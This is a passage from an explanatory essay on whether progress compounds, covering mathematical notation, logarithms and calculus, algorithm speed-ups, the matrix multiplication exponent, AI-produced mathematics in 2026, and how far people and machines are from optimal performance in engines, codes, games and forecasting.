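Despite these reservations, Astra's result is strong evidence that training can produce a faster learner within a task. It is weaker evidence that earlier learning speeds up later learning after training ends, because ARC Prize scores each game as a first encounter and Astra's notes last only as long as the game. Harlow tested his monkeys on 344 problems in a row and found that their second choices improved. A comparable test would let a model keep its notes from one game to the next and check whether it needed fewer moves to understand the fiftieth game than the first.

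## What does the history of mathematics show?

Mathematicians have kept their notes from one problem to the next for thousands of years. A correct theorem stays correct and copying a method takes almost no effort, so mathematics is a good place to look for gains that help produce further gains.

### Notation, logarithms and calculus

Around the year 820 al-Khwarizmi, a scholar in Baghdad, explained in words how to solve equations such as "a square and ten of its roots equal 39". He did not use negative numbers, so he needed separate rules for six kinds of equation. From about 1600 European mathematicians wrote letters for known and unknown quantities alike. Once they also accepted negative numbers, one formula covered all six kinds:

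if ax² + bx + c = 0, then x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

In al-Khwarizmi's example, a is 1, b is 10 and c is −39, so the quadratic formula gives x = 3 or x = −13, while his rule gave only 3.

Logarithms, which the Scottish landowner John Napier published in 1614, turned multiplication into addition. In the version that became standard, the logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that equals it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms:

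log(a × b) = log a + log b

Multiplying 3,847 by 5,296 the long way takes 16 multiplications of single digits, with carrying, and then a sum of four rows. The answer is 20,373,712. With a five-figure table, the steps are:

1. Look up log 3,847, which is 3.58512.
2. Look up log 5,296, which is 3.72395.
3. Add them to get 7.30907.
4. Find the number with that logarithm, about 20,374,000.

The result is off by about a thousandth of one per cent. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers the long way takes 64 multiplications of digits, while using logarithms still takes three look-ups and one addition, though the table must be bigger. Logarithms also reduce finding a cube root, which is very laborious by hand, to dividing a logarithm by three and looking up the result.

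Someone had to make the tables first. In 1624 the English mathematician Henry Briggs published the logarithms of 30,000 numbers to 14 decimal places, which he calculated partly by taking dozens of square roots in a row. By the late 1660s mathematicians had a much quicker way, a series for the natural logarithm:

ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …

Three terms of the series for ln(1 + x) give ln 1.01 correct to eight decimal places. The series came out of the work on areas that was developing into calculus, so a new method made logarithms, an older tool, easier to calculate.

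Before calculus, each curve needed its own argument. Archimedes found the area between a parabola and a straight line by filling it with triangles. Each round of triangles adds a quarter of the area of the round before, so the total area is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 times the area of the first triangle. That method depends on the parabola. In the 1630s Bonaventura Cavalieri worked out the areas under the curves x³ to x⁹ one power at a time.

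Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz showed that finding an area is the reverse of finding a slope. The slope of x³/3 is x², so the area under x² between 0 and 3 is 3³/3, or 9. The slope of x⁶/6 is x⁵, so the area under x⁵ between 0 and 3 is 3⁶/6, or 121.5. Anyone with a list of slopes could read it backwards as a list of areas, and Leibniz's notation let students apply the rule without repeating the proof. In the 1830s, however, Joseph Liouville proved that some areas, including the area under the bell curve, have no formula made of ordinary functions.

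These cases show that mathematical tools save work and sometimes help make better tools. As with Maudslay's lathes, nobody recorded the effort behind each advance, so the cases can't show whether progress sped up.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithms leave a better record, because mathematicians can count the steps each one needs. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, sorts small groups and then merges them, and it takes about 20 million. For ten names, the number falls only from 45 to at most 25, so the value of a better algorithm depends heavily on the size of the problem.

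Merge sort also left almost no room for later methods to use fewer comparisons. Each comparison has two possible results, so it can be guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining orders. A million names can be arranged in so many orders that no method based on comparisons can guarantee to sort them with fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons.

In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT published a survey of 113 families of algorithms (a family is all the known ways of solving one problem). They drew on 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent had improved at least as fast as computer hardware.

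An algorithm family that hardly improved may have reached its limit early, as sorting did, or every attempt to improve it may have failed. These two cases have opposite implications for whether ideas are getting harder to find, and counting improvements does not distinguish them. The survey also considered only exact answers and worst-case performance, so it leaves out approximate methods and much of the fine-tuning that matters in practice.

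Researchers have measured practical gains in optimisation solvers, programs that find the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply 50 shops from five warehouses. Linear problems allow fractional quantities, but integer problems require some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline sends, which makes them much harder to solve. Researchers can separate the gains due to better algorithms from those due to faster hardware by running old and new solvers on the same machine. Thorsten Koch and colleagues did this in 2022 for solvers from about 2001 to 2020.

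| Type of problem | Speed-up from hardware | Speed-up from algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 times | 9 times | 180 times |
| Integer | 20 times | 50 times | 1,000 times |

Algorithms for linear problems had improved much faster before that. Robert Bixby, who founded two solver companies, estimated a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms between 1988 and 2004. That is nearly 12 doublings in 16 years, compared with about three in the later period. The slowdown is probably real, but the two estimates use different test problems. Koch and colleagues also warn that their method understates progress because it leaves out problems that the old programs could not finish.

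Some of the gain for integer problems came from old mathematics. In 1958 Ralph Gomory found a way to add limits, called cuts, that rule out fractional answers without losing any whole-number ones. For decades most specialists thought Gomory's cuts were too unstable to use. In the 1990s, more than 30 years after his discovery, researchers found that the cuts worked well once they were combined with the faster linear algorithms and other kinds of cut in a modern solver.

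### Matrix multiplication and its limit

Matrix multiplication has an unusually complete record of progress towards a known limit. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices is a sum of n products of two numbers, and there are n² entries, so the school method takes n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n to which any method can reduce the number of steps, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. It can't be below 2, because writing down the answer takes n² steps.

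In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though with more additions. A large matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of smaller matrices, which can be split the same way, so the saving repeats at every level. Doubling the number of rows and columns, n, then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, and the exponent of n falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.807. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, ten levels of splitting reduce the number of multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

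| Year | Upper bound on ω | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 8 times |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 7 times |
| 1978 | 2.796 | 6.94 times |
| 1979 | 2.780 | 6.87 times |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 5.74 times |
| 1986 | 2.479 | 5.58 times |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 5.19 times |
| 2012 | 2.373 | 5.18 times |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 5.17 times |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 5.17 times |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

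Every bound on the matrix multiplication exponent from 1986 to August 2026 came from Strassen's "laser method". The method starts with a calculation that takes few steps and contains many overlapping matrix multiplications, then discards enough of it to leave separate ones. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) describes how Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.388 with a better starting calculation, then 2.376 by combining two copies of it. Later researchers analysed more copies and discarded less, but their gains became smaller and smaller.

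In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound by 0.000162 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They restated the optimisation problem so that they could solve larger versions, wrote a new algorithm for it, and refined the algorithm with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Google has also used to speed up training its AI models. In October 2026, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* lowered the bound by another 0.00001776.

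For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the August improvement would cut the work by about 0.15 per cent and the later one by about 0.016 per cent, if only the exponent mattered. But the running time is roughly C × n^ω, and a lower exponent can come with a much larger constant C. A method with exponent 2.25 and a constant 1,000 times as large as Strassen's would be faster than Strassen's only for matrices with more than about 240,000 rows. The constants in the laser-method algorithms are so large that nobody runs them, and the small reductions in the exponent were valuable mainly for the ideas behind them. Weinstein (2026) reports in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that even simpler fast methods struggle to beat conventional ones in everyday use.

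On 2 October OpenAI released a proof, found by an unreleased AI model, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 2.25 for matrices of complex numbers. It lowered the bound by about 0.121, roughly 25 times as much as all earlier gains since 1990 combined. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains the proof and extends it to every number system in which division works. The proof starts with a way to multiply polynomials using few multiplications of numbers. Two polynomials with ten coefficients each have a product with 19 coefficients, which one can recover from its values at 19 points. That takes 19 multiplications instead of 100. The proof then breaks large polynomial multiplications into smaller ones until the pieces are matrix multiplications.

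The same approach gives even better results for long, thin matrices. Multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² one takes hardly more than n⁴ steps, again ignoring constants, which is close to the minimum because the answer has n⁴ entries. Amanov and colleagues also prove that no combination of the proof's ingredients can bring the exponent for square matrices below 9/4.

That barrier applies to one method, and the laser method had barriers too. In 2014 Andris Ambainis and colleagues showed that simply analysing more copies of Coppersmith and Winograd's calculation could never reach 2.3725. Researchers got slightly past that limit by changing the analysis, but progress stayed slow until someone tried a different starting point. Progress can therefore flatten because a method is nearly exhausted, even when the problem still has plenty of room for improvement.

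It may now be impossible to lower the exponent further. In a second paper, on 24 November, OpenAI claimed that ω is exactly 9/4. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI argues that any faster method could be used to compress certain sorting networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than another theorem allows. The paper gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, five times the number of entries in the answer.

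OpenAI has published a formal version for a computer to check, but it covers a model of computation without division. On 30 November Maier knew of no one who had run the check independently and of no public assessment by a specialist. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun instead claims the exponent is 2. The two claims can't both be right. If OpenAI's is right, the 1990 bound was only 0.126 above the true value, though it was 0.376 above the lower bound of 2. Researchers may not know the true limit, so they may not know how close they are to the best possible result.

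### Proofs with thousands of parts

A long proof is a system in which one faulty step can invalidate everything that depends on it. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is among the longest. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 60 rotations that leave a regular dodecahedron looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem classifies them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

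The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about 100 mathematicians, most of them published between 1955 and 1983. If each page had a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a fatal error, the chance that the whole proof was correct would be about one in 22,000. But mathematical errors are usually less destructive, because a mathematician can often repair one lemma without changing the rest. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but the case of quasithin groups still had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with more than 1,000 pages of new argument, and most of the other parts did not need to change.

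The list makes some later proofs much easier. For example, mathematicians show that two elements are enough to generate any finite simple group by checking the families and exceptions in turn. Nobody knows a proof of this that avoids the classification. However, few people understand the whole proof of the classification, and since the 1990s a few mathematicians have been writing a shorter version before the knowledge is lost.

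Proof assistants are another way to preserve it. These programs check every step of a proof written in a formal language. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier finished checking one early part of the classification, the 255-page proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem from 1963. The work took six years, largely because the team first had to formalise the background mathematics, from linear algebra to group theory.

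Mathematicians now share that kind of background in mathlib, the largest library for the proof assistant Lean, which by late 2025 had about two million lines and more than 200,000 theorems. In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved a well-known conjecture in additive combinatorics, and volunteers checked the proof in Lean within about three weeks. The proof was much shorter and more elementary than Feit–Thompson, so the library accounts for only part of the difference in checking time.

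A formal proof can become far longer when the library lacks a result it needs. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof is 18 pages long. A later version in Lean has 1.2 million lines, more than half the size of mathlib in 2025. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) attributes this length mainly to the proof's reliance on a deep result that nobody had formalised. The written version could cite it in a line, but the Lean version had to derive it from first principles. If the derivation goes into the library, the next formal proof that needs it will be far shorter. There seem to be no figures for how often results in such libraries are reused, or how much time that saves.

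### AI results in 2026

Early claims that AI had solved Erdős's problems were unreliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems.

Bloom then helped to build a stricter test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). It contains 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, the ones Bloom thought most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, 72 hours and $300 of computing. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in about 15 hours each, and the other four solved none.

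Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. These brought the total to five solved problems, but raised spending from roughly 20,000 dollars to more than 220,000. Astra solved its original two problems in all ten attempts, and the other three in four attempts out of ten. Most of the remaining problems got between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and Astra solved none of them. Most of the problems were therefore well out of its reach at these budgets. The scores may understate its ability to find proofs, though, since it also had to formalise them.

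Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large release by OpenAI earlier that month.

Another result from that summer is easy to check by hand. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move points around using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes space near each point. The conjecture, which dates in its general form from 1939, was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had obtained from Claude Fable 5. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) gives the formula, which sends the point (x, y, z) to three new coordinates:

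- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (1, −1, 5), (−1, 2, 8) and (0, 2, −16) all to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman are among the mathematicians who confirmed the result. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture remains open, and SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that computers have confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100.

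OpenAI's release of 6 October was much harder to check. It contained 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model that OpenAI had given roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

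OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42 per cent of the main results come with Lean proofs. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland says he expects most of the work to be right or fixable but is concerned about serious errors in the rest.

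A Lean proof removes most doubt about the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

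### Have the new results made later work faster?

The 9/4 bound is the clearest example of people building on an AI result. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, Houxi Lü extended a key step, and Amanov and colleagues published their version 20 days after OpenAI's. They simplified the argument, made it more general and found its limit. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture also seems to have led to further results. Quanta Magazine reports that other important problems were solved with related techniques within a few days. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also says that the disproof inspired further work, though the company has an interest in that conclusion.

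These examples show that the results were useful to others, but not how much time they saved. Credit is also hard to assign, because AI models build on human work in turn. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results in OpenAI's August announcement used other mathematicians' recent ideas without citing them properly.

Knowing which question to ask may sometimes be enough to get a proof from an existing model. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two other models proved one of the ten results in ordinary chats after the announcement. If they did so without finding the published proof online, they could have proved it earlier if someone had asked them to.

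A refutation can also undermine results that people already use. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how long any algorithm must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis to show that other problems have no fast solution. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining the claim, but they stress that taking part does not mean they endorse it. If the disproof is correct, the main assumption of those papers is false, and researchers will have reason to look again for fast algorithms they had given up on.

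Mathematicians can build on a proof much more easily when they understand it. According to Noahpinion, Tao used AI to help him understand the Jacobian counterexample. But in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He could cite such a theorem if Lean had checked it, but he could not apply its method to the next problem.

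## How far are people and machines from the best possible performance?

The optimality gap is the distance between actual performance and the best possible performance on the same task with the same information. It matters for compounding because it shows how much is left to gain. Near the optimum, a system can improve only by getting better information, more resources or a different task. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a method has no room left to improve, as they did for sorting by comparisons and may now have done for the matrix multiplication exponent, but nobody has such a proof for most kinds of work.

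### An agent with unlimited computing power

In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power. It has the highest possible universal intelligence score. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and chooses each action as follows.

1. It lists every computer program that could be producing what it observes. Each program is a possible world, which takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards.
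2. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler worlds count for more.
3. It discards the programs that contradict anything it has observed.
4. For each possible action, it works out the total reward it could expect in the remaining worlds, assuming it keeps choosing well afterwards, and averages the results using the weights.
5. It takes the action with the highest average, observes what happens and returns to step 3.

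Suppose a slot machine has two levers, and only two programs fit the history so far. In the first program, 10 bits long, the left lever pays £1 and the right lever pays nothing. In the second, 12 bits long, the left lever pays nothing and the right lever pays £3. The longer program has a quarter of the shorter one's weight, so the shorter has 80 per cent of the total and the longer has 20 per cent. The left lever is therefore worth 80p on average and the right lever 60p, so AIXI pulls the left. If the left lever pays nothing, AIXI discards the first program and pulls the right lever from then on.

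No computer, however large, could run AIXI. Some of the programs on AIXI's list would run forever without producing the next observation, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. A computer trying to run AIXI therefore could not always determine whether to keep running a program or stop it.

Hutter also described AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It uses only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per decision, so a decision takes roughly t × 2^l steps. A limit of 100 bits, about enough to store a 12-letter word, allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. A computer that ran a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years to choose one action. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a much rougher approximation, which learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a cut-down Pac-Man.

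Even with unlimited computing power, what AIXI should do would depend on the programming language, because the language determines how long each program is. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter constructed languages in which a very short program describes a world where one course of action, such as doing nothing, earns a small reward and any other leads to no reward ever again. AIXI gives that world nearly all the weight, so it does nothing, gets the small reward it expected, and never finds out what other actions would have earned.

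A bad choice of language does less harm to an agent that only makes predictions. It keeps receiving evidence whatever it believes, so it makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, whereas an agent that acts has some control over which evidence it gets. Leike and Hutter also tried a weaker standard, under which an agent is optimal if no other does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Every agent meets that standard, because some world rewards exactly what it does. AIXI is therefore the best agent only under a given assumption about which worlds are likely.

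### The best use of limited computation

Herbert Simon thought unlimited reasoning was the wrong standard for people. In the 1950s he argued that they have too little time, information and computing power to find the best option, so they look for one that is good enough. He called this satisficing, and he used the term bounded rationality for the general idea that people reason within such limits.

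Simon's account leaves open how good is good enough. Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, tries to calculate it. Among the methods that a particular brain or computer could carry out, it looks for the one with the highest value of:

expected benefit of the decision − cost of reaching it

Suppose someone is selling a house. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and waiting for the next one costs £2,000. If the current offer is x thousand pounds, the chance that the next is higher is (300 − x)/100, and a higher offer will be better by (300 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain from waiting is the product of these, (300 − x)²/200, which is more than the cost of 2 only if x is below 280. A seller who accepts the first offer above £280,000 waits for five offers on average, sells for about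 £290,000 and keeps £280,000 after costs. One who holds out for £299,000 waits for about 100 offers and keeps less than £100,000.

Thinking also takes time and effort, and some apparent mistakes may be sensible ways to save them. When people estimate a number, they often start from a first guess and adjust it too little. In experiments that Lieder and colleagues published in 2018, people's estimates stayed closer to the first guess when taking longer was heavily penalised, and moved further from it when errors were heavily penalised. But researchers seldom know how much of a burden thinking is to a person, and if they could assume any burden they liked, they could make almost any behaviour look optimal.

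A person can fall far short of AIXI and still make nearly the best use of a human brain. A faster computer or a better method of calculation raises what that person could achieve, so the optimum for limited agents rises as technology improves.

### Gaps that researchers can measure

In engineering, physics sometimes gives the limit exactly. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work. In modern terms, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, it is:

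1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

Thomas Newcomen's steam engines of the early 1700s used steam at about 100°C and turned roughly 0.5 per cent of their fuel's heat into work. With surroundings at 15°C, the Carnot limit, which is the highest efficiency possible between two temperatures, was 23 per cent. The best gas-fired power stations now reach about 64 per cent, with gas entering the turbine at around 1,600°C and a limit of 85 per cent. Efficiency has risen 128-fold because engineers went from 2 per cent of the limit to 76 per cent, and because hotter engines raised the limit itself almost fourfold. Engineers accept some of the remaining gap deliberately, since an engine can reach the Carnot limit only by running infinitely slowly.

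Communication engineers have come much closer to their limit. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a sender can get a message through a noisy channel with as few errors as desired, as long as the signal has more than a certain minimum energy per bit, but he did not show how. Engineers use error-correcting codes, which add extra bits that let the receiver repair mistakes. To get no more than one bit in 100,000 wrong, a typical radio link without a code needs nearly nine times the minimum energy for a code that doubles the number of bits. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues reduced the energy needed to about 12 per cent above the minimum. By 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues had a code that came within 1 per cent of the minimum in simulations, though it worked on blocks of ten million bits, which are too long for a phone call.

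Psychologists compare people with an ideal detector, a calculation that uses all the information in an image. In 1978 the physiologist Horace Barlow asked people to spot places where a random pattern had extra dots. People did about as well as an ideal detector would with half the dots. They are much further from the ideal at reading words through visual noise. Denis Pelli and colleagues found in 2003 that readers' efficiency, relative to the ideal, is inversely proportional to a word's length, so it is half as high for six letters as for three. Readers have to identify each letter separately, even after a lifetime of practice on the same common words.

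Computers have also solved some games. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts, or checkers, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The world champion Marion Tinsley had lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years, so the best human play was already close to perfect. Strong players are further from perfect in some chess endings. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs calculated the best move in every position with a king and queen against a king and rook. The American champion Walter Browne bet that he could beat the program from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves. He failed to win within the 50 moves allowed, studied the ending, and on his second attempt won the rook on the fiftieth move.

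| Case | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Best error-correcting code, 2001 | about 99% |
| Gas-fired power station | 76% |
| Browne's second attempt (31 moves against 50) | 62% |
| People spotting extra dots | about 50% |
| Radio signal without a code | about 11% |
| Newcomen's steam engine | 2% |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to compare engines with eyes. But they do show that long practice doesn't guarantee a small gap, since chess masters had studied the queen against the rook for centuries and the gap in their play was still not small.

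Nobody knows the optimum for chess as a whole, but stronger programs show the minimum distance between people and that optimum. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that a one-pawn handicap was once enough to let the best human players beat a computer, and that they now need about 2.4 pawns. Nobody could have seen this gap in 1990 by looking only at human games.

### Is human intelligence close to its limit?

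Chollet thinks human intelligence may have little room to improve. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". As in his earlier work, the ratio is between the skill a learner gains and the experience it needs. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing hardly changes it. He accepts that clever individuals have not quite reached the bound, and that machines will have faster processing and far better memory. But he argues that people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

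A guessing game illustrates such a bound. With 20 yes-or-no questions, a player can distinguish at most 2²⁰ (about a million) possibilities, by halving those that remain each time. A player whose questions always split them one third to two thirds gets about 0.92 bits of information per answer instead of 1, and needs 22 questions on average. No player, however intelligent, can reliably distinguish that many possibilities with 19 questions.

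The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, had suggested something similar a year earlier. He pointed out that Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics but only fairly smart when recommending a restaurant. Perhaps nobody could recommend restaurants much better, because so little information about them is available.

Chollet's posts don't measure how close people are to the bound. In the guessing game, everyone knows all the possibilities and that they are equally likely. In most of life people don't know this, and Leike and Hutter's result shows that the best way to learn then depends on which worlds are likely. Towell makes a related objection in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats all others when performance is averaged over every possible problem. Human learning may be close to optimal for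 the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a small group of people, and far from optimal for others.

Towell also doubts that tools can make up for a small working memory. A scientist can write 500 variables in a notebook but can only think about roughly seven at once, and so may miss a pattern that involves all 500. His example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among all their parts. Biologists had tried for decades to do this reliably with the help of computers. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built, but defending his claim about people with tools this way would require counting most future AI as a tool.

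Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if Chollet is right about the ratio. Companies can run as many copies of an AI system as their computers can handle, whereas the number of people depends on birth rates. Machines can also take in far more data than people can. Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for chipmaking. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, no bump on it would be higher than a millimetre. No single employee knows how to make them, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across the workforce. With enough sensors, an AI system might collect these tricks and quickly test new ones without being any cleverer than the staff.

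Factors such as energy and money limit these advantages, but a perfect conversion ratio does not. If a learner needs at least ten experiments to master a technique, a thousand copies of that learner could still master a thousand techniques at once. In Jones's model, the copies count as extra research effort, which can produce further gains even if each researcher gets no smarter.

A gain near a bound can also look small on one scale and large on another. Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it makes the tasks a system can finish ten times as long. The larger figure can also mislead. Ord warns that the average time between failures can go to infinity even if a system has become perfectly reliable only at a narrow set of tasks.

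Chollet has a stronger case when he rejects the idea of an unlimited IQ. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject the idea of a single scale from less to more intelligent. They expect AI to be superhuman at some tasks and make surprising errors at others, even within one field. But if ability is that uneven, the distance from the best possible performance will also vary between tasks, and a general claim that people are near it needs evidence from each kind of task.

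### Errors that nobody can avoid

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will surpass people by a wide margin, as it did in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks. At other tasks, they expect a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and think people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

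Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecast is f, the average score is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the part that a better forecaster could remove. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and scores 0.21 on average. Someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.25, the same as someone who says 50 per cent.

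A score alone does not show how much of the error a better forecaster could remove. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. A perfect forecaster would get that score on events that each had a 91 per cent chance of going the expected way. But superforecasters could also get it on events that someone with better judgement could predict almost perfectly. The true probabilities are unknown, so the only practical test is to see whether anyone does better on the same questions.

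The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. An election looks much less uncertain to someone who has interviewed half the voters than to someone who has seen three polls. A faster reader can learn more in the same time, and can therefore reach a lower error than a slower reader who reasons equally well.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions are tricky to make precise, because they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as a forecaster's overconfidence or a persuader's limited patience. If those weaknesses don't count, their prediction about forecasting would hold even if an AI system beat every human forecaster by being better calibrated.

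The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overturn any list of things AI cannot do. That could defeat a list based on the weaknesses of current models, but it does not answer the argument from chance, because no amount of intelligence can predict the toss of a fair coin. The disagreement is about how much political outcomes depend on chance.

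### What weather forecasting shows

Meteorologists have spent a century working on weather forecasting, where some error is irreducible. In the 1960s Edward Lorenz found that tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they ruin the forecast. He later estimated that useful forecasts of daily weather could reach about two weeks ahead.

Without computers, people were far from that limit. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson published the first attempt to calculate the weather. He needed about six weeks to work out a six-hour change by hand, and he predicted an enormous rise in pressure on a day when it hardly moved. His equations were broadly sound, but the starting data were not smooth enough, and nobody could calculate fast enough for a forecast to be useful. Computers, satellites and better models later extended useful forecasts by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as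 good as a five-day one had been ten years earlier.

The remaining gap in weather forecasting is much smaller and hard to close. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting the error in the starting measurements to a tenth would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes from about ten days to as many as 15. This implies that errors double roughly every day and a half. A second tenfold cut would add less, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large ones.

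AI has brought weather forecasts closer to the best possible accuracy and reduced the computing they need. In 2024 Google DeepMind published GenCast, a model trained on four decades of weather data. It was more accurate than the leading European system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures, and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip.

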